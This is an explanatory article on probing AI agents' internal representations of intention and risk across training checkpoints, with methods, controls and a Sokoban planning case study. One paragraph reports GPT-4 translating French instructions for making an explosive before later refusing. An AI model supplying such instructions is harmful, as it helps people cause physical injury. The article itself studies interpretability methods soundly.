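# How representations of intention and risk develop during the training of AI agents

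## What counts as an intention or a risk inside an agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over many steps. It may play a video game, steer a robot or, if it is a language model, work through a task one command at a time. Most such agents run on a neural network, which is often trained by reinforcement learning. Developers let the agent act, score the results, and adjust the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. They don't write plans or warnings into the network by hand, so any information it carries about what the agent will do or what may go wrong formed during training. Researchers can find out when it formed by saving copies of the network at intervals and examining the internals of each copy.

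The literature uses "intention" and "risk" loosely. Each term refers to at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### A grid with a goal and a trap

Take a board of seven squares by seven. The agent stands on one square, another square holds a goal, and another holds a trap. At every step the agent receives an observation, here the whole board, and picks an action: up, down, left or right. It then receives a reward, which is just a number. Say that each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 10 and falling into the trap loses 10. Goal and trap both end the episode, which is one run of the game from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. (Many systems count later rewards for slightly less; the example ignores this.)

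The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to probabilities of actions. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from any position if it keeps following its policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures performance now, from value, which measures it in the long run. For example, stepping onto the square next to the goal earns −1, but that square has a value of 9, because the next move earns −1 for the step and 10 for reaching the goal.

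In the agents that matter here, the policy is a neural network. The board goes in as a list of numbers, several layers of arithmetic transform it, and four probabilities come out. The numbers in between are the network's activations, and they change with every new board. The weights, which are the multipliers in that arithmetic, change only in training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a known point in training. An agent loaded from an early checkpoint plays as badly as it did then, with the activations it had then. Most research on the insides of networks does not use early checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that this research treats the trained model as static.

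### Reading the activations

A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something. The usual way to look for one is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure: researchers freeze the original network, run it on many inputs, record the activations, and train a separate classifier to predict some property from them. A linear probe computes

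$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $g$ turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

In the grid example, researchers let the agent play a few thousand episodes, save its activations at every step, and then label each step with what happened afterwards, such as whether the agent passed the trap on the left or on the right. They fit the probe on some episodes and test it on others. If the probe can predict the turn from activations saved five moves earlier, those activations carry information about it. That is enough to make them an intention representation, which is one that predicts the agent's own later actions or the outcome it is heading for. Likewise, a risk representation only has to predict a loss, a danger or a harmful outcome before it happens.

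A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid much like this one and tried to recover the contents of each square from its activations. On 11 by 11 boards, a linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network used as a probe identified 75.7%. The linear probe alone would have suggested that the model had hardly any map of the grid. But a more powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. The controls for this belong with the methods of measurement.

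### Three things called intention

In the most literal sense, an intention is a plan of the actions the agent is going to take. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to output the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations recorded just after the model finished its written reasoning, the best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For five moves in a row, the best accuracy was 7.3%, using activations recorded before the reasoning began. Guessing would get about 0.1%, so there is a signal, but it is weak. Guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, because routes on a grid tend to continue in the direction they started.

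A goal, in the second sense, is an outcome the agent pursues across situations. It stays the same when a wall moves and the agent has to change its plan, which makes it much harder to identify than a plan. Suppose the goal square is always in the top right corner during training. An agent that seeks the goal square then makes exactly the same moves as one that seeks the corner. No probe fitted on those boards can distinguish the two goals, because both give every step the same label. Only new boards with the goal square somewhere else can separate them.

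Some work studies how an agent represents other agents' intentions. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks and tested whether one agent's activations predict which landmark each of the others will end up covering. Such a representation is an estimate of another agent's goal, which is closer to perception than to planning. An agent could estimate others' goals well without having a stable goal of its own.

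### What it would take to show intent

Philosophers have no agreed theory of intention, but *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account for machine learning systems. It starts from an informal test. If some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome, the agent intended that outcome. The paper's example is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

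The formal version lives in a causal model of the agent's situation. Leaving aside a refinement for chance, the main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in an altered world where the outcomes $Y$ are the same as they would have been under $\pi$. The set $Y$ must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects.

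Suppose our agent cares about its return and walks three squares to the goal for a return of 7, flattening a flowerbed that does not affect its reward. If a single step in the other direction were also guaranteed to bring the 10 points, that step would yield 9. This is at least as good as walking to the goal, so the agent intended to reach the goal. If the step were instead guaranteed to flatten the flowerbed, it would be no better an alternative than before, so flattening the flowerbed was a side effect.

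Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which needs no knowledge of the agent's utility. Under this version, an agent intends an outcome if it changes course when that outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. An agent trained only on such levels still went to the far right when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. The two versions of the definition coincide if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes policy only for a strict gain, which are demanding conditions for a real network.

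To meet this standard, researchers would have to find where the network represents the outcome, change the activations so that the network represents it as already secured whichever way the agent goes, and see the agent abandon its course. The same edit applied to a side effect should leave the course unchanged. A probe that accurately predicts the outcome is not enough, since a side effect such as the flattened flowerbed may be as predictable as the goal. In the usual follow-up experiment, researchers push the activations towards "turn left" and see whether the agent turns left. If it does, they have shown that a representation of the plan drives the action, but not what the turn was for.

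Such an edit could also change more than the outcome it is meant to fix, as one of Ward and colleagues' own tests illustrates. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it, naming the explosive in English. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More plausibly, the added sentence either alerted the model to what the text was about or made it favour harmlessness over helpfulness. The same problem is harder to see in edits to activations.

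### Three things called risk

Suppose the floor beside the trap is slippery. The short route to the goal takes three moves, and on the second the agent has a one in ten chance of sliding into the trap. The long route takes seven moves and is safe.

| Situation | Possible returns | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Short way | 7 (nine times in ten) or −12 (one time in ten) | 5.1 |
| Long way | 3 for certain | 3 |
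| Far corner, ten safe moves from the goal | 0 for certain | 0 |

Risk can mean a low expected return, which makes the far corner the riskiest place on the board, although nothing bad can happen there. It can also mean a small chance of a very poor return, known as a bad tail. The short way is the riskiest in this sense, although it has the highest expected return of the three. The two measures can give different rankings because, as the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the return is a random variable where chance is involved, and the value function keeps only its expectation. A probe that reads value from a network may therefore be useless for detecting danger.

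Expected return is also harder to compare across checkpoints, because it depends on the policy as well as the board. Early in training the agent plays badly, so almost any square near the trap has a low value. Later, the same square on the same board may have a high value. The correct values for a probe of expected return therefore change during training, while those for a probe of distance to the trap stay the same.

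The remaining sense of risk is harm to others. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes reward as a function of the agent's actions and observations, chosen to favour some outcomes over others. If the designers leave something out of that function, such as the flowerbed, damaging it does not lower the agent's reward. This reward does not directly train a network that starts from scratch to keep track of flowerbeds, but the network may do so anyway. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a linguistic property from networks trained on a task for which that property was not useful. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on a great deal of text about harm before it receives any reward.

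### Three grades of evidence

The weakest claim about a representation is that a probe can decode the information from it, which can be close to trivial. Because the activations are a function of the observation, and the observation includes the trap's position, a probe may well find the trap even in an untrained network. Belinkov notes that probes can extract a good deal of information from the features of networks with random weights.

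A probe is stronger evidence of an intention if it does better on the activations than on the raw observation. The board does not directly show which way the agent will go round the trap, so the route has to be inferred from it. If a linear probe on the board predicts the route just as well, the network may only be passing its input along, but if the probe does clearly better on the activations, the network has made the information easier to read. Matiisen and colleagues found this for other agents' goals, though they note that the observation already contained all the relevant information.

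The strongest grade of evidence comes from changing the information inside the network and testing whether behaviour changes as predicted. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Amnesic probing removes the direction a probe has found. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another.

A probe can accurately decode a value that the network doesn't use to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that takes three numbers and outputs their sum. The network computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the last input alone. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, these values are 5, 9 and 4. A probe reads the 5 and the 4 perfectly, but replacing either with 1,000 leaves the output at 9 because neither is connected to the output.

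Trained networks show the same gap. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image network trained to count objects, which collects its answer in a special summary slot. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from that slot with about 90% accuracy, but transplanting the slot's contents from an image with two objects into a run on an image with one changed the answer only in the final layers. A probe could read little about the count from middle-layer activations at the objects themselves, yet transplanting those activations could change the answer. The study used one network and artificial images, with 20 image pairs for the transplants, so it shows that the mismatch happens but not how often. For language, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the original work on amnesic probing, which found that how well a probe reads a property doesn't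 necessarily match how much the property matters to the task.

Arghal and colleagues encountered this problem in an actual agent. They had used probes to decode the map of the grid from single layers at a few formatting tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes). Patching single layers at those tokens did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they patched all layers at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the chosen action. They call these experiments preliminary, and it remains unclear whether the agent uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

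Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that if removing information leaves behaviour unchanged, the network may hold a second copy of it, and that a successful push may work through an unintended pathway. Still, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reaches all three grades for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

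### Time in the episode and time in training

Matiisen and colleagues tracked their decoder's performance "over time", meaning across the 25 steps of an episode, in a network that had already finished its 100,000 episodes of training. In studies of checkpoints, the same phrase refers to the change in the weights during training. Bush and colleagues measure both: their agent's plans improve within an episode as it gets more steps to compute, and the ability to form such plans appears across checkpoints.

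The effects of time within an episode and time across training can be confused. Even with frozen weights, where the agent will end up gets easier to predict as the episode nears its end. If training teaches the agent to stop wandering, so that episodes shrink from forty steps to seven, a larger share of recorded steps falls within a few moves of the end. A probe's average accuracy can then rise from one checkpoint to the next even if the network encodes outcomes no further in advance than before. To rule this out, researchers have to compare checkpoints on the same boards and at the same number of steps before the outcome.

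## Measuring a representation across saved checkpoints

Besides using the same boards at the same distance from the outcome, researchers comparing checkpoints have to decide when to save the network, which agent's episodes to take activations from, and whether to train one probe for all checkpoints or a new one for each. Each decision can change when in training a representation seems to appear.

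### When to save

Researchers need to choose the saving schedule first, because they can recover an unsaved checkpoint only by training the network again. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their Sokoban agent every million transitions (steps of play) for the first 50 million of its 250 million. Even spacing avoids the need to guess when the changes will happen within that period.

Analysing every checkpoint of a large language model can take too much compute. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, picked a handful for each of three models by looking for abrupt changes in accuracy on a grammar test and in the similarity of activations between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a small language model with public checkpoints, accuracy at choosing the right verb form rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text.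 They kept the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. This method saves compute, but it suits before-and-after comparisons better than measurements of lead time, the amount of training between when a representation appears and when the behaviour it concerns appears. Researchers who save checkpoints densely only where behaviour jumps may miss a representation that formed long before the jump.

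### Collecting and labelling activations

Researchers can load each checkpoint, let it play, and record activations from its own episodes. Bush and colleagues ran every checkpoint for 1,000 episodes to train the probes and another 500 to test them. Activations recorded this way come from situations the agent encounters at that stage of training, but those situations change as it learns. An early version of the grid agent may wander along the edge of the board and rarely come near the trap, while a later version walks past it in every episode. A probe for danger could score better on the later version only because it had more dangerous steps to learn from.

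Researchers can instead show every checkpoint the same set of states, so that any difference in the activations must come from the weights. If the states are taken from the finished agent's episodes, they will include many positions that an early agent would never reach by itself. Mixing episodes from early, middle and late checkpoints reduces this problem. If the agent has a memory, as the Sokoban agent does, researchers have to replay whole sequences of observations rather than show single boards, because the activations also depend on earlier observations.

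Some labels describe only the state. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and took their labels from chess theory and conventional chess engines. Whether a position contains a passed pawn, for example, does not depend on which checkpoint is being probed. They could therefore probe for every concept in every block of the network at many points in training, and plot what the network had learned, when, and in which layers.

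Other labels describe what the agent does next. Bush and colleagues labelled each square of the Sokoban board with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or with "never" if it would not. Researchers can assign these labels only after the episode ends, and the same square may get a different label when a different checkpoint plays.

### Fixed and refitted probes

Researchers can train a probe at one checkpoint and apply it to all the others (a fixed probe), or train a new probe at each checkpoint (a refitted probe). The two methods can give different results because a network can keep information while changing how it encodes it.

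Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe the geometry for networks that learn one task after another. They treat a feature, meaning some pattern that the network encodes, as a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations. An input that contains the feature with strength $f$ adds $f\phi$ to the activations, and a probe along the direction $r$ recovers $f$ by multiplying the two. Suppose that $r$ and $\phi$ start out as the same direction, with length 1, and that further training rotates $\phi$ by an angle $\theta$. Leaving other features aside, the fixed probe now gives

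$$r^\top (f\phi) = f\cos\theta$$

After a feature's vector rotates by 60 degrees, a fixed probe reads half the feature's true strength, and after 90 degrees it reads nothing. This is representation drift, and a refitted probe can still recover all the information. Even a refitted probe fails if the vector shrinks to nothing, and it becomes noisier if the vector turns towards those of other features, because its reading then includes some of their strengths. So if only the fixed probe gets worse, the encoding has moved, but if both get worse, the information has become harder to read. Masip and colleagues derive their exact results in a deliberately simple model, and researchers still have to measure how far reinforcement learning rotates such vectors in a real agent.

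Researchers also cannot use a fixed probe when the labels depend on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the finished grid agent always passes to the right of a trap that lies on its left. A probe fitted to that agent may use the direction that encodes the trap's position to predict "will go right". An early checkpoint might encode the trap's position along the same direction but move at random, so the fixed probe would often be wrong even though the encoding had not changed. To test whether an early checkpoint's activations predict its own next moves, researchers need labels from that checkpoint and a probe fitted to them. Bush and colleagues retrained their probes at every checkpoint for this reason.

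| Activations from | Probe | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint's own episodes | Refitted | How well the activations predict the label in the situations this checkpoint meets |
| Each checkpoint's own episodes | Fixed | How well a monitor that researchers trained once would work later in training |
| One shared set of states | Refitted | How readable the information is when every checkpoint gets the same input |
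| One shared set of states | Fixed | Whether the information stays in the same directions |

A monitor's score is the hardest to interpret, because a change in the encoding, the situations or the behaviour can lower it. Shared states can also be used with behavioural labels, as long as each checkpoint continues playing from those states and its labels come from its own outcomes.

Refitting also has a weakness, because the probe may rely on different information at each checkpoint. At 5 million steps it might predict the agent's route from the trap's position, and at 20 million from something closer to a plan. The scores would still form a smooth curve. Running both kinds of probe guards against this when the labels stay the same across checkpoints.

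### Controls

A baseline probe on the raw observation shows how much of the score the input alone can explain. It should have the same form and field of view as the probe on the activations. Bush and colleagues compared probes that saw one square with probes that saw a three-by-three patch. The wider view barely improved the probes on activations but greatly improved the probes on the raw board, so comparing a one-square baseline with a three-by-three activation probe would have exaggerated what the network adds. With behavioural labels, researchers also need to refit the baseline at every checkpoint, because an agent's behaviour is easier to predict from the board alone once it has become regular.

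Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows what can be read from random weights alone. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) included the untrained model when probing language models for grammatical information. For an agent that started as a pretrained language model, the useful comparison is the model just before reinforcement learning, because random weights are too easy to outperform. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It probed for how much of the task remained. Because it included the vision and language model that π0.5 was built from, it could show that the signal was present before any training on robot data. The signal became much clearer after large-scale robot training, and further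 training on the test tasks added little.

Researchers can test whether a probe has enough capacity to memorise its examples by shuffling the labels at random. If the probe still fits well, its success with the true labels means little. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried probes of increasing size and found that even the largest fit the true labels much better than shuffled ones. When He and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, accuracy stayed below 56% on two-way questions, where guessing gives 50%.

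The remaining control is a constant guess, which matters when one label is much more common than the rest. Say that at 90 steps in every 100 the grid agent will not pass the trap at all, that at 5 it will pass on the left, and that at 5 it will pass on the right. A probe that always answers "won't pass" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. Macro F1 exposes it. For each class $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of the probe's answers "k" that are correct, and recall $R_k$ is the share of true cases of $k$ that it catches. Then

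$$F1_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F1_k$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, and a class that the probe never names counts as zero. The constant guess scores 0.95 on "won't pass" and zero on the other two, which averages to 0.32. A perfect probe scores 1.

In Bush and colleagues' study, the single-square probe on the raw board came close to a constant guess. It scored 0.90 on "never", zero on three of the four directions and 0.23 on the other, which gives a macro F1 of about 0.23. The constant guess's score needs recalculating at each checkpoint, because the class frequencies change as the agent learns. If the grid agent later passes the trap more often and the proportions become 60, 20 and 20 percent, the same guess has a macro F1 of only 0.25.

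A probe can pass all of these controls and still track the wrong thing. The first probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues trained on the robot model's activations predicted the remaining time with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They then changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there, while the camera still showed the original task. The probe's output hardly changed, so it probably depended on the images rather than the instruction. Retraining on swapped instructions made the probe respond to them, but its $R^2$ on the ordinary task fell to 0.33. Part of that drop may come from the labels, because the researchers assumed that the robot was making no progress on the swapped task. For the grid agent, the equivalent test is to move the goal square out of its usual corner.

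### Onset and lead time

Researchers need an onset rule to decide from a curve of probe scores when a representation appeared, and they should state it before they look at the curve. He et al. used one to find when a language model's final layer begins to separate categories of words, such as nouns for animals. They counted a category as readable once a probe's accuracy reached 55%, or 5 points above its accuracy at initialisation if that was higher, and stayed there for three successive checkpoints. The comparison with initialisation excludes accuracy the probe could get from random weights, and requiring three checkpoints keeps a single chance high score from counting as onset.

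Researchers need a separate rule for dating when a behaviour appears, as in this example with invented numbers. The probe predicts which side of the trap the grid agent will pass, and the behaviour is reaching the goal without falling in. Researchers save a checkpoint every million steps and date each onset to the first of three successive checkpoints that meet the threshold, which is a macro F1 of 0.50 for the probe and a 50% success rate for the behaviour.

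| Training steps (millions) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 of the probe | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Boards on which the agent reaches the goal | 12% | 15% | 24% | 41% | 58% | 70% | 76% |

The representation has its onset at 6 million steps and the behaviour at 8 million, so the measured lead time is 2 million steps. But the probe's score crossed its threshold at some unknown point between 5 and 6 million steps, and the behaviour crossed its own between 7 and 8 million. The true lead time could therefore be anywhere from just over 1 million steps, if the crossings were near 6 and 7 million, to almost 3 million, if they were near 5 and 8 million. In general, if checkpoints are $\Delta$ apart and the measured lead is $L$, the true lead lies between $L-\Delta$ and $L+\Delta$. If both onsets fall at the same checkpoint, it is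 unknown which came first.

The measured lead depends on the thresholds as much as on the checkpoint spacing. Raising the probe's threshold to 0.60 moves the onset of the representation to 7 million steps and halves the lead. At 0.65 the lead disappears. Macro F1 and success on the board have no common scale, so there is no natural pair of thresholds. A lead time is convincing only if it holds across a reasonable range of thresholds.

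Even a robust lead time may have a mundane cause. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found that a probe could tell almost perfectly by training step 512 whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Such gaps arise partly because the final layer, which turns activations into a score for each possible next word, also starts untrained. When they fed a smaller model's activations from step 256 into its final layer from step 1,000, that layer predicted ordinary text considerably better than the step-256 final layer did.

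He and colleagues then trained small models that differed in how fast the final layer learned. In these models too, a probe was ahead of the outputs early on. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal and faster rates, but not until step 2,048 at the slowest, with only one run for each setting. The length of a lead time can thus depend on an optimiser setting. These were language models early in pretraining, and He and colleagues did not test game-playing agents. The same delay is plausible in a game-playing agent trained from scratch, because it also starts with an untrained output layer.

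### Repeating the training run

One training run gives one onset for the representation and one for the behaviour. To learn whether the order is typical, researchers have to retrain the agent from different random seeds, not just train several probes on the same agent. Bush and colleagues used five seeds for each probe, which shows that the fit is stable but not that another Sokoban agent would develop on the same schedule. McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second AlphaZero run and found that the chess concepts developed very similarly, but two runs give little information about how much development varies.

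Lead times are best calculated within each run and then compared across runs. If five agents each learn abruptly to avoid the trap, but at different times, the average of their curves rises gradually and may cross the threshold at a time when none of them learned.

### Steering at selected checkpoints

Everything up to this point is correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge of their own probes, so the last step is steering. Bush and colleagues take the vector $w_k$ that the probe learned for a class $k$, such as "steps onto this square from the left", and add it to the activations $g$ at that square:

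$$g' = g + \alpha w_k$$

The strength $\alpha$ has to be moderate. If it is too small, the intervention changes nothing, and if it is too large, it pushes the activations outside the range the network normally works in. Either way, the intervention can fail even if the agent uses the representation. As a control, Bush and colleagues added random vectors of similar length. On one set of levels, these sent the agent along the intended route in about 30% of attempts, with wide variation between vectors. A success rate of 30% would therefore not have been evidence that the agent uses the representation.

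Steering every checkpoint is rarely worth the effort. The most informative checkpoints are those saved after the representation appears but before the behaviour does. If steering already redirects the agent at these checkpoints, the rest of the network can act on the representation, and the behaviour probably appears later because the representation must first become more accurate or stronger. If steering works only after the behaviour has appeared, the network encoded the information before connecting it to action. A checkpoint from before either appears serves as a further control. Because the representation drifts during training, each checkpoint needs a steering direction from a probe refitted to that checkpoint.

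Steering a representation sometimes has no effect on a model's later layers or its actions. To change a probe's reading of a quantity such as remaining time by exactly $d$, researchers can add $\frac{d}{\lVert w\rVert^2}w$ to the activations, where $w$ is the probe's direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this to make the first layer of the robot model read as if the robot were a fifth of the task further along. Probes on all the later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become those of the later stage. The researchers steered only the first layer, so steering a different one might have had an effect.

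### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Unlike probes, which can only find what researchers thought to label, crosscoders need no labels. They build on the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 12 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 12 in the next. A crosscoder fits a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once, so each feature has the same number in all of them.

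In the version that Bayazit and colleagues use, every checkpoint $c$ processes the same text and produces activations $x_c$. The crosscoder combines these into one shared list of feature strengths, $\mathbf{f}$, and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_{\text{enc}}^{c}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,\mathbf{f} + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

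ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the crosscoder learns, and each checkpoint has its own decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{c}$. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c}\lVert x_c-\hat{x}_c\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c}\sum_{i} f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}\rVert_2$$

where the first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a charge for using features. Feature $i$ costs its strength $f_i$ times the length of its decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}$, which is the direction it adds at checkpoint $c$. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild a checkpoint's activations, its decoder vector there only adds to the cost, so training shrinks it towards zero.

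This makes the length of the decoder vector a record of the feature's history. If a feature's vector has lengths of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints, the feature grew mainly between the second and the third. The same lengths in reverse order would mean it decayed. Only the shape of the curve is meaningful, because doubling $f_i$ and halving all of that feature's decoder vectors changes neither the reconstructed activations nor the sparsity penalty. He and colleagues therefore divide each curve by its maximum. The vectors can also rotate between checkpoints while the feature keeps its number, so a crosscoder can follow information through drift that would make a fixed probe fail.

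Bayazit and colleagues demonstrated the method on pretraining. Early in training, the features that mattered most for verb agreement in Pythia-1B tended to detect specific word fragments, such as "-ans", while later ones detected whole grammatical classes, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people. New features kept appearing between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, even though accuracy on the grammar test had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared across several languages replaced many that had responded to only one.

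Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how much the model relied on a feature at each checkpoint by calculating how much its preference for the correct verb would change if they set the feature to zero. For one feature that detected compound nouns, they found an effect at 4 billion training tokens but practically none at 1 billion or 286 billion. They approximated these effects from gradients, which they note does not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

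He and colleagues applied the idea to weights instead of activations, fitting one dictionary to a model's final layer at 32 checkpoints. In the Pythia models, that layer reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. Other results depended heavily on the choice of checkpoints. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but the share fell to 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

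To use a crosscoder on the activations of game-playing agents, researchers have to run every checkpoint on the same game states, because the list of feature strengths only makes sense if every checkpoint has received the same input. The crosscoder doesn't label any feature as an intention or a risk. To test whether a feature represents either one, researchers would have to let each checkpoint play on from those states and see whether the feature predicts what that checkpoint does next.

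## When a Sokoban agent begins to represent its own plans

Bush and colleagues fully tested these methods on one kind of intention representation, a Sokoban agent's plan of its own moves. They first established that the finished network forms such plans and acts on them, then examined its early checkpoints to find out when the plans had appeared. Their evidence about the finished network is much stronger than their evidence about how the plans developed during training.

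### The game and the network

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In this version, the agent has to get four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board with walls. Moving into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent loses 0.01 points at every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 when all four boxes are on targets. These rewards can mislead a short-sighted agent, because pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, even if the box then blocks the only way to the other targets.

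The agent uses a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching through possible moves. MuZero, another game-playing system, has both. Each of the DRC's three layers keeps a memory, called its cell state, in an eight-by-eight grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers at each position.

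At each step of the game the network encodes the board as $i_t$ and then updates its internal state three times before it acts. These updates are its internal ticks. If $s_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the previous step, then

$$s_{t,0}=s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n}=f_\theta(i_t,\,s_{t,n-1}) \;\text{ for } n=1,2,3, \qquad s_t=s_{t,3}$$

The function $f_\theta$ has the same weights at every tick. Its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring squares, though each also receives a summary of the whole board.

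Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million transitions on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. This doesn't prove that the agent plans, since a large set of rules of thumb might achieve the same rate. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

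### A plan laid out on the board

For each square, the researchers probed for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box sits two squares to the left of a target and the agent is about to push it onto the target. For the box concept, the box's current square and the square between it and the target are both labelled "right". If no other box is going to move, every other square is labelled "never". Together, the box labels trace the route of every box.

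A single-square probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself. The table gives macro F1 scores for the finished agent, calculated here by averaging the scores Bush and colleagues publish for each class.

| Probe reads | Agent's direction, one square | Agent's direction, 3 × 3 patch | Box's direction, one square | Box's direction, 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
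| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The probe on the network's activations does much better than the probe on the raw board, even when both see the same patch. The raw-board probe is not the best possible method for reading the board, because it is linear and sees only nine squares, so it can't take account of a target on the far side. The comparison still shows that the network has combined information from across the board and made it readable at the square it concerns.

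Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained larger probes, each reading a layer's whole cell state, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only modestly better than probes on the raw board, so the agent's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. Arghal and colleagues used a decoder to predict a language model's next ten moves in order. Such a decoder could do badly on an agent that stores its plan in another form, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the agent has no plan.

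### Plans that improve while the agent stands still

An agent that plans should benefit from more time to plan. Bush and colleagues forced their agent to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. These "thinking steps" gave it 15 extra ticks. At every tick, they decoded the plan and compared it with what the agent went on to do. The plan became more accurate over the 15 ticks in all three layers. The agent hadn't moved any closer to its goal, so the improvement can't come from the episode nearing its end.

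They then built levels where extra thinking should help. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target, it earns a point but seals the corridor. The agent needed more thinking steps for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed none at length 2, two at length 10 and three at length 14. In the examples they show, the decoded plan at first has the agent pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target. A path then grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and once it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to send the box elsewhere.

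A search backwards from the target would produce this pattern. But any network in which most information moves between neighbouring squares would probably take longer on longer corridors, because the information needs several ticks to cross the board. The corridor results therefore don't rule out a simpler mechanism, and deciding between the two would require understanding the network's circuits.

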